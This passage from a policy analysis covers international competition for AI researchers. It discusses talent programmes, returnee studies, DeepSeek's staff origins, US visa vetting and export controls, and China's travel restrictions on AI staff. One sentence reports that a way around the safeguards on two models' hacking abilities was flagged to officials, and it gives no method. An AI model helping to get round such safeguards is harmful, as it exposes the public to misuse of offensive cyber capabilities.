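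Such offers don't always bring people in. Kunpeng aimed to attract 200 experts in five years and had recruited 48 by June 2022. The small city of Zhuji had more than 200 applicants for talent programmes in 2022, but only eight of the previous year's successful candidates had returned to China. Some overseas chip experts reportedly feared that a programme could suddenly lose government support, or that joining one would lead to an American investigation.

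A more open scheme, the Excellent Young Scientists Fund (Overseas), pays 1 to 3 million yuan over three years to scientists under 40. The East is Read's *China adds science funding for young global talents* (2025) reports that China added an extra round in July 2025, while the United States was cutting its research budget. Recruits must give up their foreign jobs. One host, China CDC, offers temporary housing, start-up money, at least four researchers and places for three graduate students a year, according to its *Invitation to Apply for the 2026 National Natural Science Foundation of China* (2026). Applicants normally need three years' work abroad after a doctorate, and time in a company's research department counts. A researcher at Google could therefore apply, but the grant would usually take them out of industry, because the host is usually a university or research institute.

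Strider's *The PRC's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposal by the city of Beijing for a "New Thousand Talents Program" to recruit 1,000 top scientists in AI and other fields.

These sums are generous for a young academic but not for staff at a frontier lab. Even Qiming's $700,000 is less than half what the average OpenAI employee received in stock in 2025.

China's K visa, which took effect on 1 October 2025, offers young science and technology graduates entry but no money. Applicants don't need an employer or an invitation, and holders may take part in academic exchanges and "relevant entrepreneurial and business activities", according to Beijing Municipal Government's *China to Launch New Type of Visa for Young Science, Technology Professionals*. On those terms, the visa seems to suit a founder better than an H-1B does, but it was hard to get in its first months. When the news site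 Domino Theory called the Chinese consulates in Los Angeles and Tokyo in late 2025, both advised against applying for it if the applicant wanted to reach China soon. Wilde (2025) reported in *So… What's Happening With China's K-Visa?* that embassies had still not published detailed procedures by late December. Many young Chinese people also objected to the visa because of the added competition for jobs.

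Britain's Global Talent visa already works and lets its holder start a company without a sponsor. Britain issued 6,655 of these visas in 2025, about the same as in 2024 and 10% below the 2023 peak, according to Times Higher Education's *UK talent visas stagnate as MAC review gets under way* (2026). The total includes artists as well as scientists and engineers. A Global Talent Taskforce, which reports to the prime minister and the chancellor, also tries to attract entrepreneurs and investors, according to the UK government.

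Britain also has a £54 million Global Talent Fund, which covers recruits' relocation and research costs in full and their families' visa fees, according to UKRO's *UK universities and research institutes delivering the Global Talent Fund announced*. Freelance Informer's *Labour to spend £54m to recruit up to 80 foreign researchers* gives the target as 60 to 80 people, including the members of recruits' teams. That is £675,000 to £900,000 each over five years. In 2026 The London Weekly reported ten new recruits, after a first group of eight, in fields including AI, clean energy and life sciences. All 12 host organisations are universities or research institutes. The fund is about a fifteenth of the $1.1 billion that Ineffable Intelligence raised in its first round in London.

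The European Union's Choose Europe initiative, announced in May 2025, set aside €500 million over three years for researchers, largely in response to American cuts. France had already launched its own €100 million campaign, according to Times Higher Education's *UK finally unveils £54 million global talent scheme* (2025). Both mainly targeted academics.

In July 2023 Canada offered 10,000 work permits to holders of American H-1B visas, allowing them to work for almost any Canadian employer. Applications reached the limit in about a day. This shows strong interest but not how many people moved, since they could get the permit and stay in the United States. In November 2025 the Canadian government promised a faster immigration route for H-1B holders and C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers.

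The Gulf states offer long-term residence, high pay and ample computing power. The United Arab Emirates has a ten-year "golden visa" that does not require a sponsoring employer. It also hired Eric Xing, a professor at Carnegie Mellon, to run an AI university in Abu Dhabi, and set up a state research institute that released the Falcon language models. Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a state-owned AI company, in 2025.

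### Who accepts an offer to return?

The best evidence comes from the first four cohorts of Young Thousand Talents, recruited between 2011 and 2013. *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compared scientists who accepted an offer with scientists who declined one. The sample had 399 who accepted and 73 who declined, according to *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary from SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. The two groups looked quite different before anyone moved.

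| Before the move | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Those who accepted were still strong researchers. They ranked in about the top 15% of early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames by number of papers, while those who declined ranked in the top 10%. The two groups differed more in their jobs, since most people who accepted had been working in someone else's laboratory, while most who declined had their own.

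The researchers then matched the returnees with scientists who had similar records but stayed in universities abroad. After moving, the returnees published 27% more papers than their matches. They also published 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the position usually held by the head of the laboratory. With funding and team size held equal, that ratio fell to 1.4, so money and staff account for roughly 70% of the returnees' lead in last-author papers. Their advantage was largest in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs costly equipment and big teams.

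The programme seems to have worked by giving capable people their own laboratories several years early. It was also cheap, costing under 0.5% of China's academic research budget according to Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost*. Matching can't rule out that people went home because they already had unusually good prospects there, but the effect of funding is easy to believe. Funding may also explain some moves that no programme arranged. In *Overseas scholars drawn to China's scientific clout, funding*, Teng (2026) counts at least 20 prominent scientists who moved to China in a year. Academics there told her that money and growing prestige were drawing people the government had not targeted.

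For AI, this suggests that a research director at OpenAI is a poor target, because they resemble the scientists who declined. An engineer two levels down, who knows how to run a large training job but has no team of their own, might well accept and could be very useful to a new lab. But a university post would waste much of what they know unless the university had thousands of chips.

### Did a programme bring about Moonshot?

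Yang Zhilin graduated from Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2015 and earned a PhD at Carnegie Mellon, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang write that he returned to China that year to start the company, and they mention no recruitment programme.

Yang already had ties to China from his student days, when he co-founded Recurrent AI, a Beijing company that later worked with Huawei on a large language model. By 2021 he was writing papers with colleagues at Tsinghua and the government-backed Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, including one that introduced GLM, the model family that Z.ai now develops. When ChatGPT made investors eager to fund Chinese competitors, Yang already had a reputation, colleagues and some experience of running a company in Beijing.

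Yang also had access to far more money than a talent programme pays. Moonshot raised more than $1 billion in early 2024, in a round led by Alibaba, while the largest ordinary grant from the Excellent Young Scientists Fund is about $418,000. He may have received an unpublished award, since Qiming does not publicise its recruits' names, but a sum of that size seems unlikely to have decided whether Moonshot existed.

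The state may have helped him in other ways. It pays for much of Tsinghua's research and supported the Beijing academy, so it helped create the group of people he came back to. A founder who had never left could have benefited from that group too.

Local officials have had more direct success with at least one company outside AI models. Xinhua's *Going home, young sci-tech returnees plug into China's innovation drive* (2026) describes how a delegation from Hangzhou visited Han Bicheng in Boston in 2018, when he was a Harvard PhD student working on devices that connect brains to computers. Months later he moved his core technology and research team to Hangzhou, where officials helped him set up. Xinhua is China's state news agency and has a strong incentive to choose a flattering example. Still, the officials recruited an existing team and gave it a place to work, which is closer to gaining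 a lab than hiring a professor is.

### How France got Mistral

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in the spring of 2023. All three are French and studied at leading French schools. Lample also earned a master's degree at Carnegie Mellon before he joined Meta's research lab in Paris, so he is in a sense a returnee. Mensch worked at Google DeepMind's Paris office. None of them needed a visa, and France launched its €100 million campaign to recruit foreign researchers two years after they founded the company.

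France recruited companies that employ researchers, rather than the researchers themselves. DeepMind announced its Paris office in March 2018, as President Macron was launching a €1.5 billion national AI strategy. France also gives companies a tax credit for research and subsidises those that employ doctoral students. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who later co-founded Mistral AI, both did their doctorates at Meta's Paris lab, where they could use more computing power than a French university would have given them.

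It is hard to say how much credit the government deserves for this, because the companies came partly for the people who were already there. Meta's lab was already three years old when Macron launched his strategy, and Yann LeCun, who then ran Meta's AI research, knew how many good mathematicians France produced.

Mistral raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, before it had a product. Lightspeed, an American venture firm, led the round, and France's public investment bank took part. Mistral is still not among the main labs at the frontier. It was founded eight years after Meta opened its lab in France, and during that time the results of the lab's research belonged to Meta. This route is slow, but a foreign lab that trains dozens of people can produce several founders, whereas relocating one researcher depends on the government having chosen the right person.

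### DeepSeek's home-trained researchers

DeepSeek depended even less on recruitment from abroad. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied at Zhejiang University and paid for the lab with profits from his hedge fund. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the 223 people credited on DeepSeek's first five papers, using the institutions listed on their publications in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research. Of the 201 people with known affiliations, 111 had only ever listed Chinese institutions, and 49 had listed an American one. Of those 49, 31 had spent just one year in the United States.

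A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had worked only at Chinese institutions, a nearly unchanged share, and another 80 had some American affiliation. Among contributors who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China.

The 70.3% figure for DeepSeek comes from a sample of people who worked on a Chinese company's papers. That sample leaves out almost everyone who went to the United States and stayed at Google or Stanford, so the figure is not the rate at which Chinese researchers go home. Sheehan and Zhuang started with Chinese researchers already at American institutions, and only ten of their 100 went back. Both results can be true. If anything, 70.3% is lower than one would expect from a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers.

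This may be partly because the catalogue confuses people with similar names. Its 2025 data lists a children's hospital in Boston and a pharmaceutical company in New Jersey among DeepSeek authors' current employers. It records Liang as moving back and forth between China and the United States, although the usual accounts place his whole career in China. It also lists a period at Microsoft Research in Britain for Daya Guo, one of the main authors, but he did his doctorate jointly with Microsoft's lab in Beijing.

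The two studies also differ on DeepSeek's core team. In the 2025 study, 14 of the 28 core members with known affiliations had worked only in China, compared with ten of 31 in the 2026 study. Both core teams should consist of the same 31 people, because anyone who wrote all seven papers also wrote the first five. A few may have taken posts abroad between the studies, but changes in the catalogue seem a more likely explanation.

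False matches with people abroad would make DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. The catalogue also misses anyone who studied abroad without publishing, which has the opposite effect. "About half never left China" is probably as precise as these data allow. The 80 people with American ties are reportedly the most cited in the group, with an average of 4,108 citations, but that finding needs even more caution because a few false matches with senior researchers of the same name could raise the average a lot.

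### Could a country stop a rival's lab by refusing to train its researchers?

Zegart and Johnston describe American universities as stepping stones for researchers whose skills end up strengthening China. They recommend that the United States compete harder to keep these researchers, and repeat this recommendation in Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025). Someone could instead conclude from the same evidence that the United States should refuse to train them.

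If the United States had done this years ago, the policy would have affected at most 80 of the 271 DeepSeek authors, or 30%, assuming the Hoover figures are accurate. Many of them would still have become AI researchers, in China or in countries such as Britain and Singapore. DeepSeek would have lost some useful experience, perhaps including that of several important people, but more than two-thirds of its authors would have had the same careers.

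The 2025 study lists 65 American institutions, nearly all of them universities, hospitals or companies outside AI. Google is the only frontier developer among them. Affiliations on papers can miss industry jobs, but there is little sign that DeepSeek's staff learned to train large models inside American frontier labs. They seem to have learned it mostly at work in China, with help from published research. To withhold that help, the United States would have to restrict papers and open models, which a student visa rule does not do.

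If the United States had kept out everyone in the Carnegie sample, it would have lost almost nine researchers for each one it denied to China. That could be worthwhile only if one returnee helped China as much as nine who stayed helped the United States. Yang Zhilin may have done so, but no visa officer in 2015 could have picked him out, and without his lab, Moonshot, China would still have had its five other main labs.

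A ban introduced now would also take years to have much effect, because new doctoral students rarely lead a lab within five years. By then, China will have trained several more classes of its own students.

### Do money and chips matter more than a few people?

DeepSeek's funding supports the view that recruitment works only where money and computing power are already available. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) reports that Liang led a 50 billion yuan funding round in 2026, with 30 billion from large institutions that included the Chinese government. The round was worth more than 16,000 times the largest grant from the Excellent Young Scientists Fund. A government that invests in a lab with an existing team doesn't have to guess which researcher will build one.

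But money isn't enough either. The United Arab Emirates has had capital, chips and well-paid foreign researchers for several years. Its Falcon models briefly led a popular ranking of openly downloadable models in 2023, but the country still has none of the main frontier labs. Abu Dhabi had to recruit nearly all of its senior people from abroad, and those who leave are hard to replace because the local pool is small. Access to American chips, which need export licences, has also been uncertain.

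Recruiting a distinguished researcher can also fail to produce a frontier lab because the researcher prefers other methods. Song-Chun Zhu, a very distinguished researcher, left the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2020 for a Beijing institute that the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* calls "lavishly funded". He doubts that large language models are the way to general intelligence and is pursuing other approaches. These may turn out to be right, but the institute hasn't given China another frontier lab so far, which was predictable from his views.

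The opposing view is that a few people can be decisive, and Canada offers the best example in AI. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto, helped by a Canadian research institute that paid for time away from teaching. He kept working on neural networks when few others did, and in 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built an image-recognition system that changed the field. But Google bought their small company the next year, Sutskever later helped found OpenAI in San Francisco, and Canada did not gain a frontier lab.

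Taiwan did better with Morris Chang, an executive who had spent his career in the American chip industry. The government recruited him in 1985 to run its industrial research institute. Two years later he founded TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips, and the government put up nearly half of the money. The institute supplied engineers, and the Dutch company Philips contributed technology and capital. One recruit does seem to have been decisive, but it's hard to imagine Chang succeeding without that funding, staff and technology.

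A returnee is therefore most likely to add a lab where an experienced leader is the only thing missing. China came close to this in 2023, when it had investors looking for teams, many graduates, and companies with stocks of Nvidia chips. But even there, Yang may have been replaceable. Yan Junjie founded MiniMax after training entirely in China, and Alibaba invested in Moonshot and also in several of its competitors. If Yang had stayed in Pittsburgh, some of his funding would probably have gone to those competitors.

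The returnees with the most recent frontier experience have tended to join large companies. At least two high-profile researchers moved from Western to Chinese AI companies in 2025, although the Australian Institute of International Affairs says no such moves have been publicly reported. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a long-serving Google researcher, to lead work on its models, and Tencent hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI. Both companies were already training large models, so China gained the researchers' knowledge but no additional lab. Researchers thinking of following them now have to consider whether China would let them leave again.

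## How does security vetting change where researchers can work?

Security vetting can keep a researcher out of a country, a company or a single project. As of December 2026, no American rule bars foreign nationals as a group from working at frontier labs. The government came close to imposing one in June, when an export order led Anthropic to block its foreign staff from using its newest models for about two weeks. Vetting can prevent theft, but it also drives away people who pose no threat, and some of them know enough to help a rival.

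### Visa screening

Since June 2020 the United States has refused student and exchange visas to some Chinese researchers because of where they have studied or worked. *Proclamation 10043* (Trump, 2020) suspended the entry of graduate students and researchers with ties to any organisation in China that "implements or supports" military-civil fusion, the Chinese strategy of acquiring civilian technology for the army. Study, work, research and funding all count as ties. The order exempts undergraduates, green-card holders and the spouses of citizens, and officials can make exceptions for fields that would not help the strategy. The secretary of state decides whom the order covers, and it has no end date.

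The order doesn't name the organisations. *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials*, by Chodorow Law Offices, treats the Pentagon's June 2026 list of 188 "Chinese military companies" as a partial guide to them. The list includes Baidu and Alibaba, which is suing over its listing. Alibaba is one of China's main frontier labs, so an engineer who has worked there might now have trouble getting a visa for an American PhD. The engineer could still apply for an H-1B or an O-1A, because the order doesn't cover work visas. But consular officers can refuse any visa if they suspect the applicant will export sensitive technology illegally.

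The government can also revoke the visas of people already in the country. It revoked those of about 1,000 Chinese scholars under the 2020 order, according to Time. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with links to the Communist Party or in "critical fields". Two weeks later Trump said that Chinese students were welcome as part of a trade deal, and in August he talked of admitting 600,000. Students who lose a visa can't use it to re-enter the country, and the government can try to deport them. Even those who keep their visas may hesitate to travel home. Several Chinese engineers and researchers told Sheehan and Zhuang that American customs officials had confiscated and searched their electronic devices or those of people they knew.

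In Britain, most foreigners who want to do postgraduate study or research in certain sensitive fields, including AI, need a certificate from the Academic Technology Approval Scheme (ATAS). The Foreign Office decides mainly on whether the person's knowledge could help a foreign weapons programme or army. Citizens of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other friendly countries are exempt. People who are refused a certificate can choose a subject that doesn't require one. Established researchers can also use the Global Talent visa, which doesn't require a certificate.

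Both countries' rules therefore most affect people early in their careers. Li, an analyst at the Singapore research school RSIS, similarly says in ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026) that elite researchers and founders may still find ways to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. Most immigrant founders of American AI startups seem to have arrived as students, so a rule on student visas could reduce the number of founders years later.

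### Deemed exports inside a company

A researcher with a visa may still be unable to do parts of the job. American export law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's home country, called a "deemed export". The rule exempts green-card holders but covers an Indian or Chinese engineer who has waited ten years for a green card.

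The employer must work out when it needs a licence, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to grant one. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials check for signs that the technology might end up elsewhere. Until they decide, the employee can do any work except the controlled work. Companies can share some controlled technology with nationals of partner countries without a licence, but not with nationals of China. Separate rules cover military technology, and the government's policy under those rules is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

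Aerospace and chip companies have worked under these rules for decades. They write technology control plans, which set out who may see what and how the company will check. AI labs have an extra problem, because a model can produce controlled information on request. Someone testing whether an unreleased model could help build a biological weapon might receive controlled information in its answer. Just Security therefore recommends that labs log what staff ask their internal models and what the models answer.

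The government went much further on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person anywhere could use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another company had warned officials of a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for all customers.

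Two weeks later, the department lifted the requirement for Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June, it withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

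The legal basis for the order was shaky. Mayer Brown notes that the department had never treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department had also advised companies since 2009 that using software over the internet was not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued. But the government could send another lab a similar letter at short notice. The head of the export bureau told Congress that this one had not needed a review by other agencies, according to S&P Global (2026).

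The Information reported that some officials had considered a general rule barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but that industry objections kept it out of an executive order on AI that Trump issued in June. Trump took a milder approach in a presidential memorandum that month, directing security agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies. These partnerships could include help with vetting staff.

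### Security clearances and government laboratories

A security clearance lets someone see classified information. A government agency grants it after investigating the person's foreign ties, debts and much else about their background. Normally only citizens qualify. People who are denied a clearance can usually appeal, and they can still do unclassified work, which includes most jobs at a frontier lab.

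A company can still lose government business because it employs foreign staff. In March 2026 the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, wrote in court papers that Anthropic's reliance on staff with ties to China was one of the concerns behind the department's dispute with the company. The Washington Post reported this in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

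Some members of Congress want to bar certain foreign nationals from the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories. Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) describes the GATE Act, a bill that would keep out nationals of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba unless the government granted a waiver. It would also end their existing access. According to figures from Senator Tom Cotton, who backs the bill, the laboratories formally employed about 2,100 Chinese nationals in the 2025 fiscal year, and another 1,300 had long-term research assignments there. Representative Pat Harrigan introduced the bill in the House on 13 August, according to AIP's *Guarding American Technology from Exploitation Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would not apply to private AI companies, but it would give supporters of a wider ban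 a precedent.

### How labs screen their own staff

The leading labs now have their own security departments. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need permission to enter the building where the company's main AI team works. Anthropic has also told investors that people have applied for its jobs under false identities.

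A company decides whom to hire and what each person may see, within legal limits. Federal law generally forbids rejecting someone because of their national origin. California requires an employer that commissions an outside investigation to tell the candidate what it covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons, whose organisation works against economic espionage, told senators that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. Someone who fails one lab's screening can apply to another, but an employee on an H-1B who loses their job over it depends on the 60-day grace period. The Trump administration has proposed ending that period, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026).

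Pressure on labs to hire Americans grew in October 2026, when the FBI arrested a Saudi engineer at OpenAI who was accused of planting a recording device there (Goswami, 2026, *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*). Prosecutors had not charged him with spying for a foreign government, and as of mid-October the government had not said whether he was acting alone. In response to the arrest, the investor Shaun Maguire and Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons company Anduril, renewed their calls for the industry to focus on hiring citizens. In April, Katrina Mulligan, of OpenAI's national security team, had argued for a faster path to citizenship for foreign AI staff, saying that only half of the world's 300 best AI researchers were American.

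### The China Initiative

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative in late 2018 to find and prosecute economic espionage. It charged more than two dozen academics, many of them with failing to disclose ties to China rather than with theft. By late 2021 MIT Technology Review had identified 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, nearly 90% of them of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, which understates the prosecutors' success because many of the others lived abroad and had never faced trial.

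The cases against academics went badly for the government. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu of the University of Tennessee. A jury convicted Feng Tao of the University of Kansas on four counts, but judges later threw out all four. The best-known conviction that stood was of Charles Lieber, an American-born chemist at Harvard who had lied about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan. He now works in Shenzhen, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs.

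The US Department of Justice ended the China Initiative in February 2022. In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) argued that the programme had found little or no evidence of trade secrets passing to China early. Thorp edits the *Science* journals and was writing about university research, much of which scientists intend to publish anyway. The argument is weaker for AI companies, which keep their methods secret.

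Many scientists were afraid even though nobody had accused them. Xie, Lin and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities for *Caught in the crossfire* (2023). Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers, 42% were afraid to do research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. According to a summary by the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 45% were avoiding applying for federal grants.

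Worried people had more reason to answer the survey, so these percentages are probably too high for Chinese American scientists in general. Thinking about leaving is also much easier than leaving. Only 13 of the 100 Chinese AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed had moved to institutions outside the United States by 2025. However, the survey covered professors in many fields, whereas AI researchers have well-paid alternatives in industry, which does not depend on federal grants. Xie and colleagues also examined the affiliations on published papers and found that a growing number of scientists were returning to China.

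Researchers who stay may get less done. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* examines investigations into scientists' foreign ties by the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research. Scientists who had worked with colleagues in China produced fewer life-science papers afterwards, and their papers had less impact. Two of the 12 scientists interviewed for the study had lost their funding for several years.

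### The case of Qian Xuesen

People who oppose strict vetting often cite Qian Xuesen, who came from China to study in the United States in 1935. He became a leading rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. During the Second World War he held a clearance and advised the American military. In 1949 he applied for citizenship.

In June 1950 the US government withdrew the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen's security clearance because it believed he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied. Without it he could not do much of his work, and he decided to go back to China. Officials then detained him and stopped him from leaving because of what he knew. He spent five years under surveillance until the United States let him go in 1955, during talks with China over American prisoners.

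China put Qian in charge of its new missile research academy in 1956. The country tested a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970. Dan Kimball, a senior US Navy official in 1950, later called the treatment of Qian the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

Qian's case shows that a single vetting decision can give a rival country the leader of a major programme. It doesn't show how often this happens, because people remember Qian for what he went on to build and have forgotten most of the others who lost clearances. It also doesn't show that China would have failed without him, since the Soviet Union supplied missiles, designs and engineers in the late 1950s, and other scientists trained in America had also returned to China. Qian might have returned even if he had kept his clearance, though his application for US citizenship suggests that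 he meant to stay.

Qian's experience is most relevant to AI when a country already has money and staff and needs someone to lead them. China now has several such leaders, so one more would probably make less difference than he did.

### Should the rules depend on nationality?

Anyone who copies a lab's model weights gets the finished model without paying to train it, and stolen methods could save a rival months of failed experiments. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets. He had copied more than 1,000 files about Google's AI chips and data centres while setting up his own AI company in China, so the theft could have helped to create a new lab.

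A background check may not identify someone who will later steal secrets, because an honest employee can come under pressure after being hired. Chinese law obliges citizens to assist the country's intelligence services, and officials can threaten an employee's parents or siblings in China. In January 2026 a group of senators made this argument about the national laboratories, according to MeriTalk, and added that Chinese nationals were arriving faster than the Energy Department could vet them. If vetting cannot detect this risk, a ban by nationality at least excludes some of the people who could be pressured.

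Nationality is a crude guide to that exposure, however. An American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai faces the same pressure as a Chinese citizen whose parents do, and a Chinese citizen with no family in China may face much less. A ban on Chinese nationals would also have missed Lieber. Rivals can acquire a lab's capabilities without an employee's help. American agencies warned in September 2026 that Chinese companies were training their models on the outputs of American ones (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

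The United States would also lose far more people through a ban than it would keep from China. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the country were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Just Security. In a Quincy Institute brief, Simon (2026) calls exclusion by nationality "strategic self-harm" and prefers safeguards limited to sensitive fields. The Federation of American Scientists argues that researchers the government shuts out have more reason to take their ideas to a rival.

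The case for a ban depends on how much damage one theft would do. If a single copy of the weights could let a hostile government skip years of work, losing hundreds of honest researchers might be acceptable. But very few employees need to be able to copy the weights. Just Security suggests basic checks for most staff, a closer look at foreign contacts for those who use unreleased models, and the toughest vetting for the few who could move the weights or switch off a model's safeguards.

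That seems better than a ban, but it protects weights much better than methods. A lab can restrict access to its weights, but its researchers need to know the methods to do their jobs and will still know them when they leave. Keeping that knowledge from China would require excluding many more people or controlling where researchers go next. China has begun to do roughly the latter with its own researchers.

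### Why vetting could weigh more on new labs

Much of the cost of vetting is the same whatever the size of the company. Suppose security staff, secure offices and monitoring cost $5 million a year. A lab with 5,000 employees would pay $1,000 per employee, while Discovery Loop, with a founding team of 43, would pay about $116,000. As with the H-1B fee, Discovery Loop could easily afford this, but a startup with $4 million in the bank could not.

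Delays may harm small labs more than the expense does. A large lab waiting for an export licence for an engineer can move that engineer to other work and give the controlled task to a colleague. In a team of ten, the engineer may be the founder or the only person who can do the task. Small companies also have less influence in Washington. Anthropic won back access for its foreign staff after two weeks of negotiations with the Commerce Department, and an unknown lab might have waited much longer. The government may also help the big labs with vetting first, because the June memorandum is about securing the most advanced models.

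A new lab may have nothing the government wants to control until its models approach the frontier. Strict vetting at the large labs could create competitors if foreign researchers who lose access to the best models resign and start their own companies.

But those researchers might know less when they leave than earlier founders did. When labs restrict access to buildings, models and code, each employee sees a smaller part of the work. A group starting a frontier lab then needs to recruit more people to get all the knowledge it needs, and a few close colleagues may no longer be enough.

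## How is China stopping AI researchers from leaving, and what has that done?

China reportedly requires some founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies to get official approval before travelling abroad. In September 2026 it extended this to some of their spouses and children, and a new regulation gave ministries another ground for banning people from leaving. The founders of the AI company Manus could not leave China for about five months while regulators undid its sale to Meta. There is still little evidence on how many researchers the controls have kept in China or driven away.

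### From travel warnings to exit approval

China has restricted foreign travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and staff of state-owned companies for years, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026). Employers commonly hold people's passports and return them only for trips the employer has approved.

Private AI companies came under similar pressure in early 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. On 1 March the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers, though not ordering them, to visit the United States and its allies only when strictly necessary. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, officials feared that travellers might leak sensitive information, that American companies might acquire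 valuable technology, and that the United States might detain an executive to gain leverage over China.

DeepSeek's executives soon forbade some of the people who develop its models to travel abroad freely, three people familiar with the company told Osawa and Liu (*DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded*). NDTV reported that DeepSeek's parent hedge fund, High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key research staff. Officials in Zhejiang province, where High-Flyer has its headquarters, were also screening investors before letting them meet DeepSeek's managers.

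Later accounts disagree about when this began, but March 2025 is the best-supported date. Asia Business Daily's *Confiscation of Employees' Passports, Ban on Overseas Travel* reported it on 22 March 2025. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* gives March 2026, which must be an error, because the same article places it shortly after R1's release. AI Tool Briefing's *China Locks Down AI Talent* (2026) gives December 2025, but credits that date to Bloomberg in one passage and to an obscure website in another. High-Flyer may have collected more passports that December, but the practice was about nine months old by then.

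Reports differ on who gave the order. Osawa and Liu describe a decision by company executives, whereas Asia Business Daily attributes it to the government. The Next Web reports that companies present passport collection sometimes as their own policy and sometimes as official guidance. The companies justify it by saying that staff may see information that counts as a state or commercial secret.

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that people doing advanced AI work of strategic importance now needed approval from the authorities before going abroad. This applied to some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Nusca (2026) notes in *China restricts travel for top AI talent* that it was unclear whether officials were choosing people by seniority or by role. The Next Web says the controls are spreading to several thousand researchers but gives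 no source for that number.

On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. Officials had recently begun explaining the wider restrictions to the people affected, who included well-known startup founders. The approval requirement is not a complete travel ban and may not apply to the families of everyone on the list, according to Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the report. Beijing plans to add more people to the list over time, according to another summary, InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026). None of these reports identifies a published rule on who needs approval or how to challenge a refusal.

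### What Orders 837 and 841 allow

In mid-2026 China's cabinet, the State Council, brought in two regulations that give officials formal powers over some of the same people. Order 837, in force since 1 July, governs Chinese investment abroad and limits sending technical staff out of the country. It mainly affects companies that want to set up or expand a foreign business and move engineers there. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, advise companies to take particular care when they relocate a core team or when a change of ownership would take technology overseas. They recommend checking such plans against the rules on outbound investment, export controls, data and employment.

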